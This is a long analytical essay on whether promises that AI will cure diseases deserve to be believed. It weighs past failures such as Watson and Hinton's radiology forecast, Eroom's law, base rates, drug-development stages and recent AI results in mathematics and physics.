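IBM's Watson computer system beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and the company soon applied it to medicine. According to Respectful Insolence's *IBM Watson* (2017), IBM announced that Watson would revolutionize cancer care by analyzing patients' data, experts' advice and the thousands of studies published every year, then recommending treatments. In 2013 MD Anderson said it was using Watson in its "mission to eradicate cancer". IBM didn't say when Watson would revolutionize cancer care, which makes it harder to show that the company broke its promise.

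In September 2017, three years after IBM began selling the product, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the medical news site STAT reported that Watson was still struggling with "the basic step of learning about different forms of cancer" and that only a few dozen hospitals had adopted it (republished by the broadcaster KQED). Peng (2017), in *Moon Shots Cost More Than You Think*, quotes their finding that IBM had published no scientific papers on how the product affected doctors and patients. The following year STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. IBM's engineers and doctors at a New York cancer hospital had trained the system largely on a small number of invented patients. MD Anderson had by then dropped its own Watson project after spending $62 million, and in 2022 IBM sold most of its health data business.

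Watson failed partly because the AI was not good enough. Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists, the doctors who read X-rays and other scans, went wrong in a different way. Hinton, who helped invent the neural networks behind modern AI, told a 2016 conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

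Both deadlines have passed. In a 2025 article in *Works in Progress*, Deena Mousa reported that American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places that year and had trouble filling their vacancies. *The New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than when Hinton spoke. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been talking only about analysing images and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

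That defence is fair for reading images. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more breast cancers with 44% fewer scan readings. But by one estimate that Mousa cites, radiologists spend only about a third of their working time reading scans. They spend the rest talking to patients and other doctors, choosing and supervising scans, and teaching. Hospitals also ordered more scans as reading them became quicker. Someone choosing a career would have needed to discount Hinton's forecast almost completely, even though the technology he described was real and improving.

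The human genome followed the same pattern. Sequencing finished in 2003, two years ahead of the original schedule, but the treatments were late. Tools for reading genes and proteins also improved about as fast as von Eschenbach hoped. Of the four promises, only Watson's failed mainly because the technology itself fell short. The record therefore mostly supports a large discount on promises to turn new technology into treatments. It is much weaker evidence about whether powerful AI will arrive on time.

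### Eroom's law

*Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), by the drug industry analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues, measures the problem across the whole drug industry rather than in four cases. It divides the number of new drugs American regulators approved each year by the industry's inflation-adjusted spending on research and development. That ratio halved roughly every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a total fall of about 80-fold. Scannell called the trend Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law.

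Research tools improved enormously over the same decades, so a drug executive who had foreseen the improvements would surely have predicted a rise instead of a fall. The team estimates that a chemist in the 1990s could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year as a chemist in the early 1980s. High-throughput screening, in which robots test huge collections of compounds against a protein, cut the cost of each test about tenfold from the mid-1990s. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster.

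Scannell made the same point about AI in a recent paper with David Shaywitz, a doctor and longtime drug industry adviser, and others. *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026) describes genomics and high-throughput methods as important advances that brought no obvious improvement in the industry's overall productivity. Those tools also produced impressive technical results, so similar results from AI are poor evidence that patients will benefit.

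In 2012, Scannell and his colleagues suggested several reasons for the decline. One is that every new drug competes with all the old ones, many of them now cheap. They compared this to a music business in which nobody could sell a song unless it was better than the Beatles. They also blamed regulators who grow more cautious after each scandal, and companies that respond to failure by spending more. They thought the industry had relied too heavily on screening vast numbers of molecules against single proteins, when older methods that tested fewer compounds directly in animals may have better predicted effects in people.

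There are two problems with using Eroom's law as evidence against AI. We can't tell from it what genomics and screening contributed, because if drugs were becoming harder to find anyway, the new tools may have prevented an even steeper fall. The law also stopped holding around 2010. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Michael Ringel and colleagues, including Scannell, reported that productivity had levelled off and then risen slightly. They attributed this partly to better information, much of it from genetics, about which targets matter in people. So genomics may have raised productivity after all, but ten or more years after the White House announcement. That supports long-run hopes for AI more than it supports a promise with a ten-year deadline.

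### Today's sceptics

Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist, has written about the drug industry for more than twenty years and has been responding to arguments from people in computing for much of that time. Andy Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, once argued that drug companies should learn from the speed of progress in semiconductors. Lowe replied that engineers built chips from the ground up and know the rules they follow, while nobody designed the human body. Kazimi (2026) retells the exchange approvingly in *Evolving Drug Discovery*, although he is enthusiastic about AI and runs a drug company that uses it in all its programmes.

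Lowe also doubts that existing data contains an undiscovered cure. In Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, he says nobody knows how to clean up and categorize the industry's piles of old data: "honestly, we don't even know if it can be". This directly challenges Amodei's guess that someone could make hundreds of discoveries by connecting known facts. The problem would matter less for an AI that ran new experiments, though it would have to wait for the cells and mice.

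Doudna's objection is similar. In her June interview with Bloomberg, she said that the more she learned about biology, the more it humbled her. According to the same interview, about 40% of the genes in a typical bacterial cell have no known function, which helps to explain her humility. Hassabis hopes to simulate a yeast cell, which is more complicated than a bacterium. A month later, in Bloomberg's *Jennifer Doudna* (2026), Doudna said that AI was an incredible tool for speeding up scientists' work but did not replace them, because it did not produce "the new ideas that come out of left field".

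Eric Topol, a cardiologist who has written several books on AI in medicine, is a "superfan" of Hassabis, according to The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*. But he points out that doctors have no cure for diabetes, Alzheimer's or heart disease, and he calls the idea that new drugs will change everything within five or ten years unrealistic. "There's no precedent for that," he said, in remarks quoted in *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype* (Huffington, 2026).

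The arrival of antibiotics is probably the nearest thing to a precedent. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026), which makes the optimists' case, notes that infections caused about a third of American deaths in 1900. Gregory Armstrong and colleagues calculated in 1999 that the death rate from infections fell by 8.2% a year between 1938 and 1952, when sulfa drugs, penicillin and streptomycin came into use. At that pace, a death rate falls by 57% in ten years. This was one of the best decades in the history of medicine, but the decline was still well short of the 95% reduction that Amodei's essay called possible for cancer. Topol is right that nothing has happened on the promised scale, though this decline was more than half as large.

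Karl Lauterbach, a doctor, epidemiologist and former minister, went further than Topol and called Amodei's timeline impossible. Constantin reports that other doctors and a biotechnology executive also objected. Past failures can only make a new promise improbable, so Lauterbach also needs to show that no route to the goal is fast enough. That is fairly easy to argue for Alzheimer's, which develops over decades, but harder for some cancers.

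Emilia Javorsky, a doctor who has worked in laboratories, start-ups and clinical trials, has made the most detailed case for a large discount. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) recalls reading, when she lost her father to cancer of the oesophagus, that 20% of patients survived for five years. When she looked again 14 years later, the figure was 21.9%. She believes medicine is held back by a lack of good data, sensible incentives and a faster way to run trials, rather than by a shortage of intelligence. In the Center for Humane Technology interview *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*, she said there are already more scientists than there are laboratory benches and money to support them.

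Amodei thinks the shortage is of talent, so he could reply that a surplus of ordinary PhDs does not create more of the rare scientists he has in mind. But Javorsky's point about benches would still hold, because even brilliant researchers need laboratories.

Some of Javorsky's statistics are weaker than her argument. She writes that medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and, by some estimates, every 73 days by 2020. Doubling every 73 days would multiply knowledge by 32 each year, which cannot be right in any useful sense. The 73-day figure comes from a projection in a 2011 article on medical education. Von Eschenbach made the same mistake of treating more papers as more knowledge when he used the growth in papers to predict cures. Javorsky uses an even faster growth rate to argue that knowledge doesn't produce cures.

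She also says that this growth has not significantly moved cancer mortality and that drug approvals have been flat for decades. But the American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, has fallen by about a third since 1991, and the Food and Drug Administration's main drug division approved nearly 50 new drugs a year in the decade to 2024, up from about 25 a year in the 2000s. This progress is slow and nowhere near a compressed century, so her conclusion may still hold.

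Javorsky praises specialised medical AI, such as systems that predict whether a drug will be poisonous or find tumours in scans, and wants more money for it. She compares the National Cancer Institute's budget of $7.2 billion with the $540 billion that she says private companies would spend in 2026 on building superintelligence. Her employer is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems and in 2025 for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prospect of curing cancer is one of the most popular arguments against a pause, so the institute's case is easier to make if that argument is bad.

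### Promises made while raising money

Javorsky suspects that technology executives use people's hopes of a cure to raise funds and deflect criticism. Much of the record fits his suspicion. The Cancer Letter noted that von Eschenbach set his goal just as the institute's budget, which had grown to $4 billion, faced only modest increases. In a budget document that October, von Eschenbach (2003) invoked a family affected by cancer, repeated the 2015 deadline and added, "We will not fail!" STAT's reporters thought IBM had rushed Watson out to prop up falling revenue. Amodei made his least hedged promise in a video for investors, and *Demis Hassabis on his rush to 'solve all disease'* (2026) appeared the same month Isomorphic Labs raised $2.1 billion.

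A claim can be true even when the person making it stands to gain. On 18 May 2020 the vaccine company Moderna announced encouraging results from eight volunteers, and on the same day it began selling more than $1.3 billion of new shares. Critics were justifiably suspicious, but six months later the vaccine proved 94% effective in a trial with 30,000 people.

A speaker's motive reduces how much a listener can learn from a promise. Suppose the listener starts out thinking the promise has a 10% chance of being true. A speaker with nothing to gain might make it nine times in ten if it were true and one time in ten if it were false. Hearing it from that speaker should raise the chance to 50%. Someone selling shares might also make it nine times in ten if it were true, but six times in ten if it were false, and then hearing it should raise the chance only to about 14%. These numbers are made up,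 but they show that a motive should move the listener's estimate back towards 10%, not below it. Beyond that, the estimate depends on the base rate and on any evidence the speaker offers.

The sceptics' motives deserve the same scrutiny. Doudna made her July remarks about AI on the day that Scribe Therapeutics, a company she co-founded, raised $128.7 million by selling shares to the public. In the same interview she said that its gene therapy was "going to be an effective way to prevent cardiovascular disease". The therapy was in Phase I, and only about one in twenty heart drugs at that stage reaches approval. She may well be right about both AI and the therapy, but a listener who discounts Amodei's claims because he was talking to investors should also discount her claim about the therapy.

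Broken promises do harm even when the speaker was sincere. Jory Bell, who invests in AI-driven biology companies, told Transformer that firms taking millions or billions to cure all disease could end up "poisoning the well" for everyone else. Cook-Deegan gave a similar warning in 2003, saying that damaged credibility "affects political clout". Someone who expects to lose credibility this way has a reason to promise less, so continuing to promise a lot is some evidence of sincerity.

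### Which cases belong on the list

The four promises at the start of this argument are famous largely because they failed. A list of bold promises leaves out most of the people who make medicines, and scientists who promise little and deliver it don't get ten-year retrospectives. Von Eschenbach's two predecessors, Samuel Broder and Richard Klausner, deliberately set no deadlines for curing cancer, so neither appears on such lists. *We've promised to cure all disease for decades*, by a scientist about to retire from a company's genetics centre, stresses that in ten years of work the centre never promised to cure all disease.

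Some advances also came faster than almost anyone expected:

- **Hepatitis C.** Until 2011 the standard treatment was up to a year of injections and pills with harsh side effects, and it cured about half of patients with the commonest American strain. Chemists first made sofosbuvir, the key new drug, in 2007. Regulators approved it in December 2013, and within another year combinations of pills were curing more than nine patients in ten.
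- **Covid-19.** Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and British regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccine less than 11 months later. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years.
- **Baby KJ.** In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated an infant's rare genetic disorder with a gene-editing therapy designed for him alone, in what Core Memory's *The Present And Future Of Gene Editing* (2026) describes as record time. It cost around $800,000 and has helped one child.

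These cases have a selection problem too, because anyone who looks for quick successes can find some. The hepatitis C and Covid-19 successes also followed long periods of research. Scientists identified the hepatitis C virus in 1989, 24 years before sofosbuvir was approved, and had worked on mRNA vaccines and related coronaviruses for many years before the pandemic.

A fairer test counts both kept and broken promises and ignores advances that nobody promised. The American government's Covid-19 programme aimed to have a vaccine available by January 2021 and succeeded, although the doses came more slowly than planned. The World Health Organization began a ten-year programme to eradicate smallpox in January 1967 and missed its deadline by ten months, which is close enough to count as success. Other promises were broken. Governments resolved in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000 but failed to. President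 Clinton called in 1997 for an HIV vaccine within ten years, and there still isn't one. A 2012 American plan set out to prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's by 2025, but the best drugs available by then only modestly slowed the decline.

| Promises counted | Kept | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer by 2015, the genome, Watson, radiologists | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| Those four, plus Covid-19 vaccines and smallpox | 2 of 6 | 33% |
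| Promises about one infection: Covid-19, smallpox, polio, HIV | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Promises about cancer (1976, 2000 and 2015) or Alzheimer's (2025) | 0 of 4 | 0% |

The base rate ranges from zero to one half, depending on which cases are counted. Adding hepatitis C to the second row, as if someone had promised it, would raise that row's rate to 43%. Dropping Watson because IBM gave no date, or marking Hinton's forecast as half right, would also change the totals. With so few cases, even an honest list leaves the true rate very uncertain. If promises of a given kind came true 53% of the time, four picked at random would all fail about one time in twenty.

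The last row is the closest match for Amodei's promise because an infection has one cause, which a vaccine or drug can attack, while chronic diseases usually have many. But three of its four cases concern the same disease in the same country, and two of those came from the same institute, so they are hardly separate tests. None of the four involved an AI that could do a scientist's job. The row is a good reason to give a promise this broad a starting probability well below 50%, but it isn't enough to choose between 5% and 25%.

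## The case for discounting each stage differently

A drug has to get through half a dozen steps, and AI could transform one of them while hardly changing the next. This difference is lost in a base rate, where each promise is either kept or broken. Many people who work on AI inside the drug industry therefore discount each step separately. They believe most of what they hear about designing molecules and much less of what they hear about curing patients.

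### Where AI already saves time

AI is already speeding up the early stages of drug development. Kazimi says one team at his company, Nimbus Therapeutics, took nine days to build a model that helped it fix a molecule with a flaw linked to dangerous heart rhythms. AI agents also rewrote a large piece of the company's design software in about a week, a job that might once have taken months. Managers at Novartis, a much larger Swiss company, think AI can cut up to two years from the roughly four years of work before human trials (Stenlund 2026, *Novartis vd*).

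Shaywitz argues that AI does best where there are enough relevant observations, a sufficiently precise goal, and fast, cheap, trustworthy feedback. Hassabis's tests for a solvable problem are nearly the same, but the two men disagree about how much of drug development meets these conditions. A chemist can learn within days whether a molecule sticks to a protein, but learning whether it slows Alzheimer's disease takes years, because researchers have to wait for patients' illness to progress, and more computing can't shorten that wait.

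A molecule that sticks to its target, which chemists call a ligand, is also far from being a drug. Public databases list more than a million biologically active ligands, but only a few thousand drugs are on the market. A drug has to reach the right tissue, stay there long enough and have little effect on the rest of the body. Some good drugs act on several targets, and Scannell told the Timmerman Report that some of the most effective may be "magic shotguns" rather than magic bullets. Clozapine, often the best drug for schizophrenia that resists other treatment, acts on many receptors, and a program searching for molecules that fit only one of them would probably reject it.

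### Why Phase II matters most

Andreas Bender, a specialist in computational drug design, led a 2026 article in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that asks why AI is visible everywhere in the drug industry except in its productivity statistics. The economist Robert Solow made the same complaint about computers in 1987. Bender and his co-authors, who include Scannell and Shaywitz, call the evidence that AI has made a difference to patients "disappointingly limited". Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into the field this decade, yet very few of its medicines have moved beyond Phase II.

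This finding is weaker evidence about the future than it sounds. A project that chose its target when AlphaFold came out in July 2021 would, at the average pace in Paul and colleagues' model, finish Phase II in early 2031. Even if AI had made drugs much better, little of the improvement would be visible in 2026. Bender's team fairly answers that many of AI's supporters said it would shorten those timelines.

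The team also modelled what would happen if AI made each step faster, cheaper or more likely to succeed by an equivalent amount. Better odds in human trials, especially around Phase II, helped most. But much of the AI work goes into finding molecules, because that is where the data are. Shaywitz compares this to looking for lost keys under the streetlight.

A rough calculation with Paul and colleagues' costs and the trade group's success rates shows why Phase II matters so much. Each approved drug requires about 36 projects at the start, 13 drugs in Phase I, six or seven in Phase II and two in Phase III. The total cost is about $1.2 billion, which is more than Paul's own figure because the trade group's success rates are lower. Only about $325 million of that is spent getting from target to molecule, because many projects stop before the most expensive part of that work. If AI made that work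 free, the total cost would fall by 27%, while doubling the Phase II success rate from 29% to 58% would cut it by 36%. Doubling the success rate would also halve the number of Phase I and Phase II trials per approved drug, a number that wouldn't change if the earlier work were free.

Cheaper discovery is still worth having because, on these figures, the search for molecules takes about a quarter of the money spent on making a medicine. Santoro (2026) writes that this search was never the costly, failure-prone part. His argument is stronger on failure than on cost, since a company that finds its molecules for free can still see seven in ten of them stop at Phase II.

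### A good score and a good decision

Bender's team distinguishes between validating a model and validating a process. Suppose a model ranks 10,000 compounds and the chemists can make only 50. A second model might be just as accurate across all 10,000 but much worse at picking the best 50. Someone validating the models by comparing only their overall scores would think them equally good. To validate the process, researchers check whether using the model changed a project's decisions, such as which experiment to run, which compound to take forward or which weak programme to stop.

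AlphaFold's victory at CASP was strong model validation. The nine-day model at Nimbus comes nearer to process validation, because the chemists built it for a decision they had to make. The hardest test is whether more drugs succeed. *Artificial intelligence and anti-cancer drugs*, a review of AI in cancer drug development, finds little independent evidence that AI raises a drug's chance of getting from the application for human trials to approval. A proper comparison would require giving a tool to some projects, withholding it from similar ones, and waiting most of a decade to see which produced drugs. Few companies would wait that long, and the tool would be obsolete by the time the results came in.

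### Better keys for the wrong locks

Daphne Koller, a machine learning researcher who taught at Stanford, founded and runs insitro, a company that uses AI to find drugs. In her 2026 essay *Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands*, she divides the work into three tasks:

- **Disease to mechanism:** finding out what in the body drives the illness.
- **Mechanism to drug:** making a molecule that acts on it.
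- **Drug to patient:** showing that the drug helps, and which patients it helps.

AI has made its most visible progress in turning a mechanism into a drug. Insitro's *Introducing Deep Phenotype* summarizes Koller's complaint that this produces "better keys" for the "wrong locks". She rejects the idea that biologists already know enough for a clever AI to find the cures hidden in their results. Amodei's hope that AI will make hundreds of discoveries by connecting known facts depends partly on that idea.

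The records of failed drugs mostly support her. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, a companion to the essay, cites a study of 640 new drugs that entered their decisive trials between 1998 and 2008. More than half failed, 57% of them because the drug did not work well enough and 17% because of safety problems.

In 1991, about 40% of drug failures happened because the body absorbed or processed the drug badly. Chemists began testing for this early and cheaply, and by 2000 the share had fallen to about 10%. Over the same period, the industry got no better at avoiding drugs that didn't work.

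A drug can fail even when it hits the right target, though. Too little of it may reach the diseased tissue, or the trial may test the wrong dose or the wrong patients. Deep Phenotype acknowledges that researchers have not measured how often each of these happens. If too little drug in the tissue is a common cause, better molecules would prevent more Phase II failures than Koller's lock-and-key analogy suggests.

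Her argument about crowding is harder to dispute. In 2024 the industry's pipeline contained about 13,600 drug-target pairings, and a quarter of them involved just 37 targets, each with 50 or more drugs aimed at it. Active programmes had nearly doubled since 2015, but the number of new targets entering the pipeline each year had fallen from about 100 before the pandemic to 30. Companies crowd onto familiar targets because they trust the biology. In *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology*, liangchang warns that making molecules cheaper could tempt companies to crowd more. The fifty-first drug for a target may be safer or cheaper than the others, but it is unlikely to eliminate a disease.

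### More cells, but not more biology

Biologists have been rapidly collecting data on single cells. By October 2024 the largest public collection held data on 169 million human cells, or 94 million without duplicates. The collection already takes up far more storage than AlphaFold's database of predicted protein shapes, so it is natural to expect AI to have similar success with cells.

Koller argues that counting cells is the wrong way to measure a biological dataset. To learn what causes a disease, scientists need to see what happens when they change a cell, for example by switching off a gene or adding a drug. One of the largest such experiments treated more than 100 million cells, but they came from only 50 cancer cell lines and received about 1,100 different treatments. Another hundred million cells from the same lines would make the results more precise, but the data would still include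 no heart cells or neurons.

Protein folding also had a data advantage over disease. The same physics folds proteins in every species, so AlphaFold could learn from bacteria, yeast and mice as well as people. Alzheimer's disease in its full form is almost unique to humans, so data from other species is less useful for studying it.

Koller has a commercial interest in her essay's claim that the industry lacks mechanisms, since insitro's business includes finding them. But the figures on crowding come from a consulting firm, and those on failures come from published studies.

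### What a better test is worth

Predictive validity is how well a laboratory or animal test forecasts what a treatment will do in patients. Tests in mice famously misled Alzheimer's researchers. Mice don't get the disease naturally, so scientists give them human genes that fill their brains with plaques, the clumps of amyloid protein found in patients. In 1999 Dale Schenk and colleagues at the drug company Elan reported that a vaccine against amyloid prevented plaques in young mice and reduced them in older ones.

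The vaccine did badly in patients. Elan stopped vaccinating in 2002 after about 6% of the trial participants who had received it developed brain inflammation. Clive Holmes and colleagues later examined the brains of eight people who had received the vaccine in an earlier trial and had since died. The plaques had almost vanished in some of them, as in the mice, but seven of the eight had still declined into severe dementia.

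The vaccine cleared plaques in patients, as it had in mice, but the mouse results were a poor guide to whether clearing plaques would preserve memory, though newer drugs that remove amyloid do slow the decline a little. Deep Phenotype reports that the two most widely used mouse models reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes in human patients, and that adding other features of the disease to the models raises this to about 42%.

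Statisticians can express predictive validity as a correlation, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. Suppose a company tests a batch of compounds and takes the top scorer into patients. If test scores and true quality both follow bell curves, then on average:

true quality of the winner = predictive validity × test score of the winner

Test scores and drug quality are both measured in standard deviations above the average compound. The best of 100 compounds typically scores about 2.5, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. If the test has a predictive validity of 0.3, testing 100 compounds yields a drug of quality 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75, and testing 10,000 raises that only to about 1.2. With a validity of 0.5, testing just 100 compounds yields a drug of quality 1.25.

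These numbers are made up, but Scannell's own calculations support the same conclusion. Innovation Endeavors' *Metrics that matter* reports that he and his colleagues found that a rise of 0.1 in predictive validity helped as much as testing 40 times as many compounds, though it adds that the exact figures are probably wrong. This is why he worries that AI trained on poor biological models would simply produce more wrong answers per second, as Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell* puts it. AI that improved the tests would be far more valuable.

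### A forecast from the head of Novartis

Vas Narasimhan runs the drugmaker Novartis and joined the board of the AI company Anthropic in April 2026. Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. In a *Financial Times* interview published on 23 November, four days after Anthropic's shares began trading, he rejected the prediction that AI would cure cancer within five to ten years.

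赵 (2026), in *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观*, reports that Novartis's CEO expects AI to cut the average time to develop a drug from 12 years to 8 over the next decade. He also hopes the share of drugs that succeed after entering human trials will rise from 8% to 12%.

If the number of drugs entering trials stayed the same, a 12% success rate would bring 50% more approvals. Ten years at that rate would produce as many new drugs as 15 years at today's pace. Amodei's compressed century would produce 50 to 100 years' worth of progress, so someone who accepted Narasimhan's figures would discount the size of the promise by 70% to 85%. If AI also doubled the number of drugs entering trials, the ten years would produce 30 years' worth and the discount would be 40% to 70%, but the doubling would require money and patients for twice as many trials. Counting drugs is a crude way to measure progress,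 since one drug as good as sofosbuvir is worth dozens of near copies.

Even these discounts assume that the improvement arrives at once, but Narasimhan expects it to take ten years. A drug that starts development in 2036 and takes eight years will reach patients in 2044. Most drugs approved before the deadline in Amodei's video will have spent much of their development under older, slower methods.

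The eight-year figure looks slightly optimistic. Up to two of the four years saved would come from early discovery. Getting a finished molecule to market takes about nine years, and Deep Phenotype estimates that AI could cut 12 to 19 months from that, mostly by finding patients and handling data faster. Together these savings would bring the average down to between 8.5 and 9 years. The Decoder reports a more optimistic forecast from Narasimhan of seven or eight years. He expects AI to sharply cut informational and operational delays, which he put at about 40% of the total time, but to have little effect on biological ones. Eliminating the informational and operational delays entirely would leave 7.2 years, so getting to seven would also require speeding up some of the biology.

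Narasimhan's figure for success may be too cautious. After AstraZeneca began checking its targets, doses and choice of patients more strictly, the share of its drug candidates that got through Phase III rose from 4% to 19%. Across the industry, drugs whose targets have support from human genetics are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. One company's results in two periods don't prove much, and liangchang argues that companies have already used the strongest genetic targets. But both examples suggest that better biology can raise success rates by more than Narasimhan hopes.

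He also gave the *Financial Times* a reason for his doubts. He estimated that people understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body and a much larger share of how code and language work, so AI can learn and predict far more about code and language. Nobody can measure that 5%, because nobody knows how much there is to understand. His comparison to code is better supported, because a programmer can run a program and see at once whether it works.

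### Could AI find the missing biology?

According to 赵, Narasimhan thinks his disagreement with the AI industry is about how long it will take to fill these gaps. Amodei expects powerful AI to do much of that work by running experiments and inventing better instruments. If he is right, the large discount on the later steps should shrink as the AI improves.

Optimists can also point out that medicine has never needed complete knowledge. Nintil's *Biology LLMs* says that scientists are far from understanding all of biology, "but that's okay". Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't work out how it relieves pain until 1971. Koller agrees that "we don't need a universal causal model in order to make medicines", but she wants AI to learn about particular diseases in depth. Shaywitz would accept a pattern that nobody can explain, as long as it reliably predicts what happens in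 patients.

AI would still need many more measurements. Humans have about 19,400 protein-coding genes and several hundred types of cell, so switching off each gene in each type would take roughly ten million experiments. Deep Phenotype puts the shortfall at about a thousandfold, but by its own figures it may be smaller. In 2025 Xaira Therapeutics switched off every protein-coding gene in two kinds of human cell, and in 2026 it extended the work to sixteen kinds of cells and conditions. If the work covered all of these genes in all sixteen, that makes about 310,000 combinations, and the shortfall is only about thirtyfold. Robots directed by AI might well close it within a few years.

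But most common diseases involve many genes acting together, and switching off every pair of genes in every cell type would take tens of billions of experiments. No laboratory will run that many, so AI would have to predict most of the results. In 2025 researchers tested five large AI models on predictions of this general kind, and simple linear formulas did as well, according to Diving into Genetics and Genomics' *AI in pharma the wrong half is winning*. Models have improved since. X-Cell is a 2026 model trained on Xaira's data, and its developers report that it can predict effects in human immune cells that were not in its training data.

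Even if AI could predict perfectly how cells behave, researchers would still need to learn what happens in patients. Suppose an AI proposes that a blood test at six months shows whether an Alzheimer's drug will preserve memory at three years. To check this, researchers need both blood test and memory results from patients in trials of several drugs, including some that failed. Shaywitz, who worked on such early signals at the drug company Merck nearly twenty years ago, recalls how much evidence his colleagues wanted before they would stop developing a drug because of one. Regulators want even more before they will accept an early signal in place of the outcome itself.

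AI might avoid some of the waiting by learning from old trials, since drug companies have records and sometimes frozen samples from patients whose later health is known. That would be quick if the records are good enough. Lowe doubts that anyone can clean up the industry's old data, but he was judging today's tools, and a much more capable AI might manage it.

Companies may also have less financial incentive to prove that a better test works than to invent a molecule, because they can patent the molecule and keep most of the profit, while the test may help their competitors just as much. Scannell has long made this point, and Shaywitz thinks disease charities, governments or groups of companies may have to pay for the work together. An AI developer with its own drug programmes, as Anthropic now has, would face the same choice between spending on another molecule and spending on a test that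 every rival could use.

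## Whether a stronger technology breaks with the record

People who expect AI to transform medicine can argue that it is a different kind of technology from those behind the earlier broken promises, so their failure rate is the wrong base rate. Von Eschenbach relied on a rising count of papers and IBM on a quiz champion, while today's AI can prove famous theorems and continue a research project overnight. How well this argument works depends on why the earlier promises failed.

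### Watson, genomics and today's AI

Watson is the easiest comparison to reject, because IBM built its cancer product for one job and had trouble making it do even that. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) separates narrow AI, which does one task, from general-purpose AI, which does many and can also operate narrow tools. AlphaFold is narrow. A general-purpose model such as Claude, working as an agent (carrying out a job by itself with software tools), can run AlphaFold's successors and decide what to do with the results.

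Researchers also measure the progress of these systems closely, whereas IBM published no papers on whether Watson helped doctors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the length of tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years.

Genomics is a harder precedent to dismiss. DNA sequencing improved even faster than AI has, and its gains were measured just as well, but the treatments still came late. Rapid, measurable progress therefore doesn't distinguish AI from earlier technologies.

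A better argument is that sequencing machines produced data but left people to make sense of it. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes the resulting problem. DNA databases now hold billions of protein sequences, and ordinary software sorts them by features that researchers chose in advance, so it misses any oddity that nobody thought to specify. A biologist looking at the sequence might notice the oddity, but there are far too many sequences for biologists to examine.

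Earlier tools sped up one step and created a queue at the next, where the work depended on a limited number of skilled people. An AI that can do their work could clear that queue, and then the next one. No previous technology could do this, which is a good reason to put today's AI in a new class.

But more attention wouldn't shorten some of the delays in drug development. A patient's body takes as long to respond to a drug designed by an AI as to one designed by a chemist. A trial needs as many patients to distinguish a modest benefit from chance, and regulators require the same evidence.

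If the people who made the old promises had had the best AI of 2026, Watson might well have worked. Von Eschenbach would have had better drug candidates sooner, but little time to test them before 2015. The geneticists would still have found thousands of variants with tiny effects, and radiologists would still have had to talk to patients. Stronger technology clearly rescues one of the four promises, and it might have shortened the delay for the others.

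So the old record is a poor guide to the parts of medicine that consist of thinking and computing, but a fairly good guide to the parts that happen inside patients.

### What AI did in 2026

AI has made its most dramatic progress in mathematics. In September OpenAI released an AI-written proof that a smooth flow does not always stay smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving liquids and gases. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. AI agents also settled the "dying percolation" conjecture by showing that a randomly broken grid contains no endless connected path at the exact point where such paths first become possible. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check line by line.

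Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, mention both proofs and add that some of the people who have used agents on open problems had no formal mathematical expertise. For their own experiment, in theoretical physics, they asked specialists for 50 unpublished problems from current research, each with an answer that was easy to check but hard to guess. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day.

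OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right without hints, at an average cost of $2.33. The team had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the specialists rechecked those problems and found that the mistakes were in their own solutions.

In these problems, a physicist applies known techniques to a new case, which the team calls "turn-the-crank" research. A calculation with a checkable answer comes late in the scientific process, after somebody has built a theory and decided which question to answer with it. In the team's experience, which they admit they can't quantify, agents tend to propose dull problems and are not good at changing direction when a problem proves too hard. Agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in physics by themselves.

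Other tests in physics have produced lower scores. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the assumptions behind published results and asked five models what would follow. Without outside tools, the models solved between 8 and 32 of the 43 problems. Tools helped four of the models complete more, but the models still made conceptual errors and left out parts of the argument.

The third body of evidence comes from AI research itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how well the company's agents do the work that its researchers hand them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) sets out the main figures:

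| Time a person would need | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents. The agents' performance is also very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that serves models to users.

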